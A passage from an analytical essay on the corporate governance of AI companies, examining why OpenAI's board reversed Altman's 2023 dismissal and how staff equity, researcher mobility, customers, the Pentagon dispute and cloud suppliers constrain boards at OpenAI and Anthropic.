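If the staff's threat to leave forced the directors to back down, we would expect the directors to have been able to resist while staff had no good alternative, and to have given way soon after one appeared. That is roughly what happened. Investors and executives put pressure on the board from Friday, but it still appointed Shear on Sunday. Microsoft then offered the staff jobs, and the board gave way within three days.

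The offer also changed what OpenAI's collapse would mean for the directors' mission. When Toner said that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission, no other company had publicly offered to hire its team. If OpenAI had collapsed then, its staff might have scattered and their work might have slowed. After Sunday night, they could have continued the same work together at Microsoft, where the nonprofit's directors would have had no say.

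Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed the letter because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. She thought Altman's return was the best way to keep OpenAI from falling apart. Fortune reported that Sutskever also signed to save the company. Both had reason to sign because they expected others to leave.

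This explanation fits the weekend talks less well. If The Verge was right, the directors were ready to resign on Saturday, a day before Microsoft made its offer. Staff did have a less certain alternative by then, because Altman was reportedly planning a new company with Brockman, and prominent venture capitalists had shown interest in it. But a start-up without computing power could not have taken on 700 people in a week, so the directors must also have been responding to something else.

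We also can't assume that everyone who signed was protecting their shares. When asked whether he had worried about losing his equity that weekend, Sutskever said, "I was not concerned." His lawyer instructed him not to say what the equity was worth. Sutskever was a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, so we can infer little from his answer about a newer employee waiting for the Thrive sale.

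### The board's failure to explain itself or prepare

The directors may instead have had a case that could have persuaded people, and lost because they handled it badly. If so, we would expect to find that they prepared poorly and that people who knew the evidence were more willing to stand by the decision.

The board prepared poorly for the dismissal. It gave Microsoft almost no notice and had no permanent successor ready. Its first interim chief executive was soon trying to bring Altman back, so the company had its third chief executive in three days. Sutskever testified that the process "was rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

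The directors kept their discussions secret because they thought Altman would block them if he found out, so they could not consult widely with staff or investors beforehand. Surprise helped them complete the dismissal but left them without allies when others learned of it. Even after the announcement, they did not discuss their evidence, although the company's executives were telling staff that nothing improper had happened.

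The behaviour of the two best-informed people is evidence against this explanation. Sutskever wrote the memo and voted for the dismissal, and Murati supplied the screenshots. During the crisis, Altman texted Murati to ask whether things were moving in a good or bad direction, and she replied, "Sam this is very bad." Both believed that Altman was dishonest, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. The full evidence did not keep them on the board's side once the company seemed about to collapse, so publishing it would probably not have kept most of their colleagues there either.

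If the board had given employees detailed accusations on Friday, some might have waited before taking sides. By Monday, it was too late for a better explanation to have that effect.

### Loyalty to Altman and distrust of the board

If staff acted out of loyalty, some would have left before they had anywhere to go, and they would have insisted on Altman's return even if the board offered other concessions. Brockman and the three researchers did resign on Friday without a public offer from Microsoft, and dozens of others announced their resignations when they learned of Shear's appointment. The letter's signatories also wanted more than job security, demanding both Altman's return and the directors' departure.

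Hwang and Lund see the employees' letter as a sign of commitment to OpenAI's mission. They argue that OpenAI had been able to recruit people from companies that paid more because those people believed in its purpose, and that such employees can stop a board that has gone wrong, as shareholders can at other companies. In their view, the letter checked the directors and saved an organisation they had been willing to destroy.

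Campbell's testimony partly supports Hwang and Lund, because she signed for the sake of the mission. But it is unclear from the letter how many others shared that motive. Someone who wanted to protect OpenAI's purpose and someone who wanted to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation both had reason to sign, and both could sincerely say that the directors were endangering the company. Hwang and Lund do not separate the two motives. Their argument would be stronger if employees had given up money to reverse the board's decision, but most stood to gain from reversing it.

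Staff also trusted Altman less than the near-unanimous signatures suggest. Murati, Sutskever and Campbell all signed the letter supporting him even though they doubted him or cared more about something else. Toner said many employees feared retaliation if they did not support him, and some reportedly felt pressure to sign. Loyalty probably mattered most among those who acted first. Once their departures and the letter made a mass exit seem likely, people who felt much less loyalty to Altman had reason to join them.

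### Dependence on Microsoft

Microsoft might have forced the board to back down even if the staff had been willing to stay, because OpenAI needed Microsoft's money and computing power. If so, there should be evidence that Microsoft threatened to withhold them, or that the directors gave way as soon as it objected.

The reports of that week describe heavy pressure but no threat by Microsoft to cut off computing power. Nadella publicly promised to continue the partnership. The board appointed Shear after two days of objections from Microsoft and other investors, which suggests that Microsoft's displeasure alone was not enough to change the board's decision. Still, the directors must have known that OpenAI could hardly run its products without Microsoft's data centres.

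How much the directors should have worried about relying on Microsoft depended on what OpenAI's mission required, which was disputed. At the trial, OpenAI's side asked Campbell whether AI development needed the enormous computing power that Microsoft supplied. She agreed that commercial products needed it, but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". A board that took her view could have pursued the mission without Microsoft, but OpenAI's employees would still have had to accept a much smaller company, with shares worth far less.

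Microsoft did well out of the settlement, though it had sought a board seat and received only an observer. Musk's lawyer pressed Altman at the trial about his conditions for returning, which he said included a new board vetted with Nadella's approval. If that is right, an investor with no legal right to choose directors had a say in choosing the board.

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* credits both Microsoft and the staff with Altman's return. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, concluded in Fortune that "[t]he capital won," but investors had been pressing the directors since Friday, and the directors held out until employees had a credible place to go. Microsoft's most effective move was to offer the staff jobs, which turned their anger into a threat to OpenAI's survival. Without the offer, the directors could have waited to see how many people really left. Microsoft also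 needed the staff to be willing to accept, because otherwise it would have had to threaten a partner in which it had invested billions.

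## Staff: equity pay and the market for AI researchers

In November 2023, many of OpenAI's staff had valuable shares to protect and could take jobs at Microsoft. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that employees' valuable shares and scarce skills will probably keep pushing companies like OpenAI and Anthropic towards profit, however well the law protects their boards from investors.

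### The superstakeholder argument

The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales introduced the term "amoral drift" in 2017 for the tendency of public companies to drop their social commitments. They attributed it mainly to takeovers. Suppose a bidder offers to buy a "clean" company and plans to raise its profits by making it "dirty". A shareholder would gain $100 by selling but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm. If the decision were hers alone, she would refuse. But if there is only one chance in 10,000 that her shares will decide the outcome, the harm counts for only 50 cents in her calculation, so she sells, as do other shareholders who reason the same way.

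Managers who want to keep control therefore make the company dirty before a bidder can. Hart and Zingales add that directors tend to think they have a legal duty to maximise shareholder value, so a company can become dirty even without a bidder.

The law professor Roberto Tallarita first applied the idea to AI companies, in December 2023, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*. OpenAI and Anthropic were both private at the time and had no dispersed shareholders for a bidder to tempt. The Harvard article therefore gives the shareholders' role to staff and suppliers. For staff, the argument runs as follows:

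1. OpenAI and Anthropic protected their boards from shareholders, whom they saw as the main threat to their missions.
2. They needed scarce researchers but, like most start-ups, had little cash and could not easily borrow. They paid staff partly in equity instead.
3. Equity gives staff a shareholder's interest in profit and appetite for risk. Employees on salary alone usually prefer a stable employer, because they fear losing their jobs, but AI researchers can easily find new ones.
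4. Staff can cripple the company by leaving, which ordinary shareholders cannot do.
5. Nobody in the company has enough power to counterbalance them, so they can push it towards profit.

The article presents this partly as speculation about what happened at OpenAI, and some of the facts have changed since it appeared in 2025.

Its claim about shareholders still holds. Anthropic's listing could have exposed the company to the takeovers that Hart and Zingales described, but the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust still choose its directors, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), so a bidder could buy every share on the market without gaining control of the board. But the share price does put pressure on the company, because it determines what the staff's equity is worth.

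### What staff own and what they would lose

Anthropic still pays in equity, but no longer because it lacks cash. It held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, as Mowshowitz notes. Its researchers may prefer shares that could rise in value, and rivals would offer them shares if Anthropic did not.

Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion on 30 June 2026, after subtracting the cost of exercising them, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. If the company's employees that September, about 5,300 people, held all the options, the average would be more than $18 million each. The filing does not disclose how the options are distributed, but early employees probably hold far more than recent recruits.

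Holders could already exercise options worth $50.1 billion of that total. The rest was unvested, and they would normally lose it if they quit. An employee's vested shares give her a reason to object to a safety delay that lowers the share price, but only her unvested shares give her a reason to stay. Suppose she has $5 million in vested shares and $10 million in unvested shares, and a delay lowers the price by 30%. She loses $1.5 million on the vested shares whether she stays or leaves, so she compares a rival's offer only with the unvested shares, which are now worth $7 million.

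Selling shares weakens both motives. In a sale Anthropic arranged in April 2026, selected shareholders, including current and former employees, sold $4.66 billion of stock. Under the listing terms that IBTimes UK describes, eligible staff could transfer up to 10% of their covered shares from the first day of trading and another 35% after the company published its 2026 results. An employee who has sold most of her shares loses less if the board delays a product or if she quits. The listing could therefore make staff more tolerant of costly safety decisions but also freer to leave over the ones they dislike.

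Equity doesn't always encourage risk-taking either. Anthropic has warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more damage than the company could insure against, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. An employee with most of her wealth in Anthropic has good reason to prevent such an incident, but much less financial reason to worry about harm the company would never have to pay for.

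Anthropic has also given its employees votes in a way that weakens the superstakeholder argument. The votes depend mainly on pledges to charity, so the employees with the most votes have given up the most personal profit. They may still want the share price to rise so that their charities receive more. The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

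### How easily researchers can change employers

California law voids almost any contract that bars an employee from joining a competitor. Since 2024 the ban has also covered contracts that employees signed in other states. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are all based in California, so their researchers can resign and start work at a rival almost at once, though they are not allowed to take code or other trade secrets with them. American antitrust law also forbids the companies from agreeing not to recruit each other's staff.

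British courts will enforce a reasonable non-compete agreement, and Google DeepMind, which is based in London, has reportedly kept some departing researchers away from rivals for up to a year on full pay. This gives a board more time, because researchers who must wait a year can hardly threaten to resume their work at a rival immediately.

Pay offers rose sharply in 2025, when Meta was recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, approached many researchers himself. Some packages reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars or even billions (Kahn and Goldman, 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*). Google and Meta also offered shares that vest unusually fast, so employees could sometimes sell them within months. Fast vesting makes a rival's offer more attractive, but it also makes it easier for employees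 who accept to leave again.

Large companies have also hired whole teams. In March 2024, four months after offering jobs to OpenAI's staff, Microsoft hired two co-founders of the start-up Inflection AI and most of its roughly 70 employees. It reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mainly to license its models. Inflection was a public benefit corporation, and its directors kept all their legal powers, but most of the people who could have carried out their decisions now worked for Microsoft. Inflection had agreed to the deal, so the staff were not revolting against its board. But the deal shows that a large company can quickly absorb a small AI developer's team and pay enough that the investors have little reason to object.

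Amazon hired much of the team at Adept in June 2024. That August, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion in a deal with the chatbot company Character.AI that brought back Noam Shazeer, a former Google researcher who had co-founded the company. Shazeer helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, then left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026).

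Thinking Machines Lab, which Mira Murati founded after leaving OpenAI, shows how hard it is for a new company to keep its staff. It raised about $2 billion in July 2025, but co-founder Andrew Tulloch left for Meta late that year. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. Reports of at least two more departures followed within a day or so.

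A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that money explained most of these moves. The researcher also mentioned earlier frustration over the company's product plans, and suggested that OpenAI may have wanted to disrupt Thinking Machines' fundraising. Kahn and Goldman add that new companies cannot match the cash pay of established ones, that their shares look riskier, and that they may struggle to get enough chips.

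A company that holds back products for safety reasons could have the same weaknesses. Ilya Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence, has said that it might release nothing until it finds a way to make powerful AI much safer, and it too lost a co-founder, Daniel Gross, to Meta. Thinking Machines survived its losses, however, so several departures in a row don't necessarily lead the rest of the staff to leave.

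### Measured flows of staff

The venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) uses its own system to track the careers of more than 650 million people. It found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and almost 11 times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse, as Fortune (2025) reported. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* adds that SignalFire expected some imbalance, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving team to recruit from.

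Zeki Data, a British firm, used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at ten companies. Its figures, which Nolan reports, leave out managers and may undercount staff who publish little about themselves. Of those who left DeepMind over the previous 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

SignalFire and Zeki give very different estimates of how many people AI companies hire for each one who leaves. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* puts the figure at two to three for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, while Zeki puts it at 22 for Anthropic.

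| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff hired from 2021 to early 2023 who were still there two years later (TechRepublic) | 80% | 67% | 78% | 64% |
| Engineers hired per departure (SignalFire) | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Not given | 2 to 3 |
| Research and advanced engineering staff hired per departure (Zeki, in Nolan) | 22 in 2025 | 5.7 in 2025 | About 2 in the third quarter of 2026 | 3 in 2025 |

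The two firms counted different jobs, and probably different periods, but the gap is too wide to treat the Anthropic figure as precise. A fast-growing company will also have a high ratio even if its staff are no more loyal than anyone else's. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and more than five times as many by September 2026, so most of its staff had had little time to leave.

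### Whether departures can cripple a large company

DeepMind has lost many of its best-known people without collapsing. Besides Shazeer, the 2026 departures included John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure model AlphaFold and went to Anthropic, and Jeff Dean, its chief scientist, who left to start a company. The AlphaFold2 paper named 29 authors, 13 of whom have left. DeepMind still hired about two research and engineering staff for each one it lost. Steady departures can slow a company's work, but they don't force its directors to meet a deadline the way OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

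A repeat of the OpenAI crisis would also be harder to organise. OpenAI had 770 employees then and more than 10,000 in July 2026, according to LinkedIn figures. A rival would struggle to find jobs and computing power for thousands of people at once. But it would not need to hire them all. Few researchers know how to train the most capable models, and it could easily make room for 50 of them.

AI may make the few employees who direct research more important. Anthropic's Claude models wrote 90% of the contributions to the company's own code in September 2026, according to prospectus figures reported in Mint. If models take over more of the routine work, most employees will have less power to hurt a company by leaving, while those who direct the research may have more. A board would then have fewer people to persuade, but each would be harder to replace.

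### Leaving over safety

Concerns about safety motivated some of the most important departures in the industry, whereas according to the superstakeholder argument, staff will use their power to seek profit. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 with several colleagues who shared his concerns, and they founded Anthropic. They could do this because their skills were scarce and investors were willing to fund them. The same conditions gave OpenAI's staff their power in 2023.

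Anthropic's founding created a second company with a safety mission and a board that shareholders could not easily control. It also gave OpenAI another strong competitor and gave OpenAI's staff another place to work. These effects work against each other, and nobody can observe how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic's founders had stayed.

A second group left OpenAI in 2024, after Sam Altman's return. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems far more capable than people, resigned in May. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He joined Anthropic, and OpenAI broke up the team. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed him to Anthropic in August to work more on alignment, and later became chief scientist of Thinking Machines.

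OpenAI used to ask departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing even their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance, refused to sign in 2024, although he said the equity made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported the terms, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity and released former employees from the agreements. Until then, the agreements may have kept former employees from telling directors and the public about some safety problems.

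The resignations continued in 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February and wrote publicly about how hard it was to let values govern actions under pressure. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics work, resigned in March over its agreement with the US military. In September Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested. Kokotajlo and Coxon were both willing to lose money, which makes them clear exceptions to the idea that equity leads staff to put profit first.

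These resignations did not force either company to reverse a decision. An employee's leverage depends on what the company loses when she goes, and a company can often keep selling its products after a safety researcher leaves. If her work mainly delayed releases, her departure may speed them up. The people who train the main models have far more leverage, but they have not made a collective threat over safety like the one OpenAI's staff made over Altman's firing.

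### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Some of those people did sign a public statement in July 2026. "Pacing the Frontier" warns that AI systems may soon automate AI research and speed it up beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing that work, but it does not ask any company to slow down now.

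SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day the letter appeared. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* gave a total of 1,224 a day later. The signatories included Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and DeepMind's head of AI safety. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, has 533 signatories from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. These totals include anonymous signatories, who made up almost a quarter of the whole list.

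Andrew Trask compared the signatures with staff numbers on LinkedIn and found that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of DeepMind's. The DeepMind figure is probably too high, because his count appears to include signatories from other parts of Google. Mowshowitz notes that a much larger share of the best-known researchers signed.

The signatories wrote that each company is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". Several described this pressure in their own comments. Saul Reynolds-Haertle of Anthropic wrote, "We can't do this unless everyone does," and his colleague Jeremy Hadfield wrote that he had seen the pressure push companies to cut corners on safety.

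This position is consistent with the incentives of equity pay. When one company delays alone, its shares lose value while its rivals' job offers stay as attractive as before. An employee gains less by moving if all the companies delay, because rivals' shares are likely to become less attractive too. She can therefore support a general slowdown and still resign over one that only her own board imposes, so the letter is weak evidence that staff would stand by a board that acted alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories, said they did not want a pause.

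Most signers also risked little, because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter and, unlike the staff letter of 2023, it contained no threat to resign. Its main effect may be on what employees expect of each other. Schulman said he signed partly to help establish common knowledge that the industry might need to coordinate. Employees had learned from each other's signatures in 2023 that a walkout was possible, and in 2026 they learned how many colleagues and competitors were worried about the pace of their own work. A board that wanted to join a coordinated slowdown could now expect less resistance from its staff.

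Employees have also backed limits that would cost their companies money. Nearly 1,000 people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen restrictions on AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk because it would not allow its models to be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The signatories were asking Google and OpenAI to turn down business on terms that Anthropic had already rejected. Their letter is stronger evidence against a purely financial motive than the July letter, though its signatories also did not promise to leave.

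### Whether a safety reputation helps a company recruit

If enough researchers want to work for a careful company, competition for staff gives boards a reason to protect safety as well as a reason to neglect it. Leike and Schulman both joined Anthropic because of its safety work. OODA Loop reports that Amodei refused to match Meta's offers in 2025. He said that matching them would be unfair to equally talented employees whom Meta had not approached, and that his staff were staying anyway. The high share of Anthropic employees who signed the July letter also suggests that the company attracts people who worry about AI, although some may have signed because their chief executive had.

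The staff flows are harder to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose enormously over the same period, so an employee who stayed out of conviction and one who stayed to get rich would look the same in the data. SignalFire published its retention figures in May 2025, before Meta's summer recruiting drive, and DeepMind retained staff almost as well as Anthropic without any comparable safety structure. The five current and former DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan attributed the departures to rivals' cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, and the appeal of shares in companies about to go public. Others missed the freedom to do open-ended research. More of the people who left DeepMind went to Meta and OpenAI combined than to Anthropic.

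A reputation for safety probably helps Anthropic recruit people who already care about it. But *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that researchers who doubt the warnings can choose a less careful company that pays more. A better test would be whether Anthropic's staff stayed after a safety decision that clearly lowered the value of their shares, but no published figures cover such a case.

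### The board that departing staff leave behind

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman warned that the people who care most about an organisation's quality may be the first to leave, so that it loses its most effective critics. Suppose that 30 of a company's 100 researchers would support the board through a long safety delay. If 20 of them leave for a more careful rival, the board keeps the same powers, but only 10 of the remaining 80 researchers would support it, a fall from 30% to 12.5%.

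When safety researchers leave, the board loses the kind of information that Sutskever and Murati gave OpenAI's outside directors, and it depends more on what managers choose to tell it.

An employee who resigns publicly can partly make up for this by telling directors, regulators and journalists what went wrong. OpenAI's board formed its Safety and Security Committee on 28 May 2024, less than two weeks after Leike's public criticism. The timing suggests the resignations added to the pressure for the committee, but the board may already have planned it. Altman was one of its first members and left it that September. The committee can now halt a release, but it still needs people inside the company to tell it when to do so.

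A rival that hires these researchers gains the support their former board lost. Anthropic's directors may now have a workforce more willing than OpenAI's to accept a costly delay, but those employees could be loyal to the founders rather than to the Trust. If the Trust's directors tried to dismiss Amodei over a safety dispute, both sides could claim to be defending the mission. Employees who joined Anthropic because of his warnings might well side with him, as most of OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

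## Customers, cloud suppliers and investors

If an AI company's board delays a product, customers can stop buying, cloud suppliers can limit the company's computing power, and investors can refuse to put in more money. Customers can act fastest, but most are too small to do much harm alone. Suppliers and investors are fewer and more powerful, and they have the most leverage when the company wants more from them, such as computing capacity or funding.

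### How easily customers can switch

Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay based on how much they use its models, as Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* reports. Unless a customer has committed to a minimum spend, it can move its work to a rival at any time and stop paying Anthropic.

Moving still has a price, which economists call a switching cost. Engineers have to adapt instructions they wrote for one model and test the replacement, and lawyers and security staff have to approve the new supplier. Suppose a board delays a model while a rival releases a better one. The rival's model would be worth an extra $50,000 a month to a customer, and moving would cost $200,000. The customer gains by moving only if it expects the rival to stay ahead for more than four months:

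shortest lead worth switching for (in months) = cost of switching / monthly gain

This customer would stay through a three-month delay. If it already used both companies' models, moving might cost only $20,000, and a lead of about 12 days would be enough to justify switching. Customers that use several models at once are quicker to leave, but they can also return more cheaply when the delay ends.

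Some large customers already avoid relying on one developer. The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin said that no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models, according to Fortune's *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Cloud marketplaces make switching easier, because a business can often choose another developer's model on the same marketplace. Anthropic made 48% of its revenue through these marketplaces in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

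Customers can also download and run open-weight models themselves, often more cheaply. They could still do this even if all the leading companies agreed to slow down, though it only helps customers whose work doesn't need the best model.

Financial Express reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that none provided more than 10%. Revenue for that period was $33.24 billion, so the five together spent about $8.3 billion. Losing one of them would hurt Anthropic, but only a much wider loss of customers would threaten the company. About 250 customers spent at least $10 million over 12 months, and more than 11,900 spent at least $100,000.

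Anthropic's figures make it hard to tell how many customers leave. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* gives a net revenue retention rate of about 900%. For every $100 that customers spent a year earlier, the same group, including those who had cut back or left, was now spending about $900. The rate would be the same if 20 of every 100 customers had left and the other 80 were spending a little over 11 times as much as before.

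The third quarter of 2026 may show how customers respond when rivals have better models. According to The Tech Portal, Anthropic's revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter, which was slow by its recent standards. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had fallen behind in practical model quality, because people disliked several of its models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. Others attribute the slower growth to a seasonal dip. If Mowshowitz is right, businesses can redirect their new spending within a few months, and a serious safety delay might last at least that long. Even so, Anthropic's revenue did not fall.

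### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, was a large customer that rejected Anthropic's usage limits. Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI developer to put its models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department demanded the right to use Claude for anything lawful, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

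On 27 February 2026, President Trump and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the government's supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. His department then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days.

Trump and Hegseth tried to cut off other customers' spending on Anthropic as well as the government's own, which an ordinary customer cannot do. They told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Amodei said the formal notice was narrower, covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts.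 After its lawyers studied the rule, Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on other projects.

#### What the dispute cost

In court statements summarised in The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*, Anthropic's executives said they expected to lose more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from Defense Department contracts straight away. If contractors also cut ties, more than $500 million in expected public-sector revenue could shrink or disappear. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, said the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

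The executives also gave examples of customers who had already changed their plans:

- One partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic had expected more than $100 million in revenue to follow from it.
- A financial technology company halved a $10 million contract because of the dispute.
- Another customer paused a $15 million contract.
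- Talks with financial institutions over deals worth about $180 million ran into trouble.

More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. This does not mean that they left, and the same is true of the customers who approached OpenAI's rivals in November 2023.

The executives wanted the court to block the government's actions, so they had reason to describe the danger in full. Rao's estimate also assumed that some customers would read the ban as broadly as possible, and a judge soon limited the ban. The immediate loss of $150 million equals about 3% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, but less than 0.5% of its revenue in the 12 months to September 2026. A slower-growing company would have found the loss harder to absorb.

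Anthropic also gained some customers. On 28 February, the day after the announcement, Claude overtook ChatGPT as the most popular free app in Apple's American store, according to LightSource. Free downloads don't replace military contracts, but they suggest that taking a public stand improved Anthropic's reputation with consumers. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 reached $16.29 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier. Most of that growth probably had nothing to do with the dispute, and nobody can measure how much more Anthropic would have earned without it.

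#### The court rulings

The government had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. A federal judge in California called the designation "Orwellian" and issued a temporary order against it on 26 March, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026). In August the California court set aside the designation under one of the laws. It also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

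In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions but ruled that its motives did not matter. Under that law, a company can be a supply-chain risk if it might "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks was manipulation. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not cover the rest of the government. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged the decision.

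While this ruling stands, a board that builds usage limits into a model risks losing American military work even if it can prove its good faith. Military contractors also have a reason to prefer suppliers whose models have fewer limits. The Pentagon had other suppliers, including OpenAI.

#### The board's part

It is unclear what Anthropic's directors did during the dispute. ETV Bharat attributes the refusal to Amodei, and his senior executives made the case in court. A safety-minded board might want to give up a contract over a usage limit, but here the chief executive wanted to as well. The dispute therefore shows that Anthropic's leaders would accept a substantial loss for a principle, but not whether the directors could have imposed the same loss on managers who wanted to keep the contract.

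### Dependence on cloud suppliers

Losing a customer reduces an AI company's revenue, but without computing power the company cannot serve any customers or train its next model. A company that relies on one cloud supplier may need months to switch, because another supplier must have enough free chips and engineers may have to rewrite software for a different type of chip.

A cloud supplier could in principle cut an AI company off within hours. Doing so would usually break a contract and lose a valuable customer, so the supplier is much more likely to use its power when the company asks for something. For example, it can charge more for extra capacity or serve its own AI teams first. The company's board has to consider how the supplier would react even if the supplier never makes a threat, as OpenAI's directors had to consider Microsoft's reaction in 2023.

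OpenAI has since spread its business more widely, making large agreements with Oracle and Amazon. In October 2025 Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal over OpenAI's new computing contracts, so it can no longer stop OpenAI from buying new capacity elsewhere. Microsoft remains an important supplier, however, because OpenAI also promised to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services.

Anthropic also buys from several companies. The table combines figures that Mowshowitz quotes from The Wall Street Journal with details from the Hindustan Times article *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

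| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | Other ties to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | Competitor |
| Google | $111 billion | Not given | Shareholder, sales channel and competitor |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Shareholder, sales channel and competitor |
| Nscale and Lambda | Up to $86 billion | To 2033 and 2034 | None given |
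| Microsoft | $31 billion | Not given | Shareholder, sales channel and competitor |

No supplier accounts for much more than a quarter of these commitments, so Anthropic is less exposed to any one of them than OpenAI was to Microsoft in 2023. But the totals understate its dependence on SpaceX over the next few years. Anthropic expects to pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which it expected to happen in December 2026. Its minimum commitment to Amazon averages less than $1 billion a month. SpaceX's fee is more than half of Anthropic's average monthly revenue in the third quarter. Elon Musk, who runs a competitor, therefore also controls one of Anthropic's most important suppliers.

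The cloud companies can put pressure on Anthropic without limiting its computing power, because they also sell its models. Anthropic told investors that it could lose business if the cloud companies gave their own models better prices or more prominent places in their marketplaces. This would also hurt Amazon and Google, since each owned Anthropic shares worth more than $100 billion at the offering price. Those shares also give them a reason to dislike an expensive delay for safety.

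#### The bills that continue during a delay

Anthropic buys computing capacity from several suppliers, which reduces the risk that one of them will cut it off. But it has committed to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft very large amounts even if it does not use the capacity. If its board delays a product, the company therefore loses revenue without saving much on computing.

The amended prospectus put Anthropic's commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. Of that, $69.8 billion was due within 12 months. The Indian Express cites an earlier New York Times count of up to $807 billion and notes that some agreements are conditional, so the final cost could be lower.

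Anthropic can easily afford a delay in the short term. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and has since raised about $105 billion from its listing and a private share sale. The total is more than three times its commitments due within a year. A delay that cut its revenue by a quarter for a year would cost it about $17 billion at the third-quarter rate.

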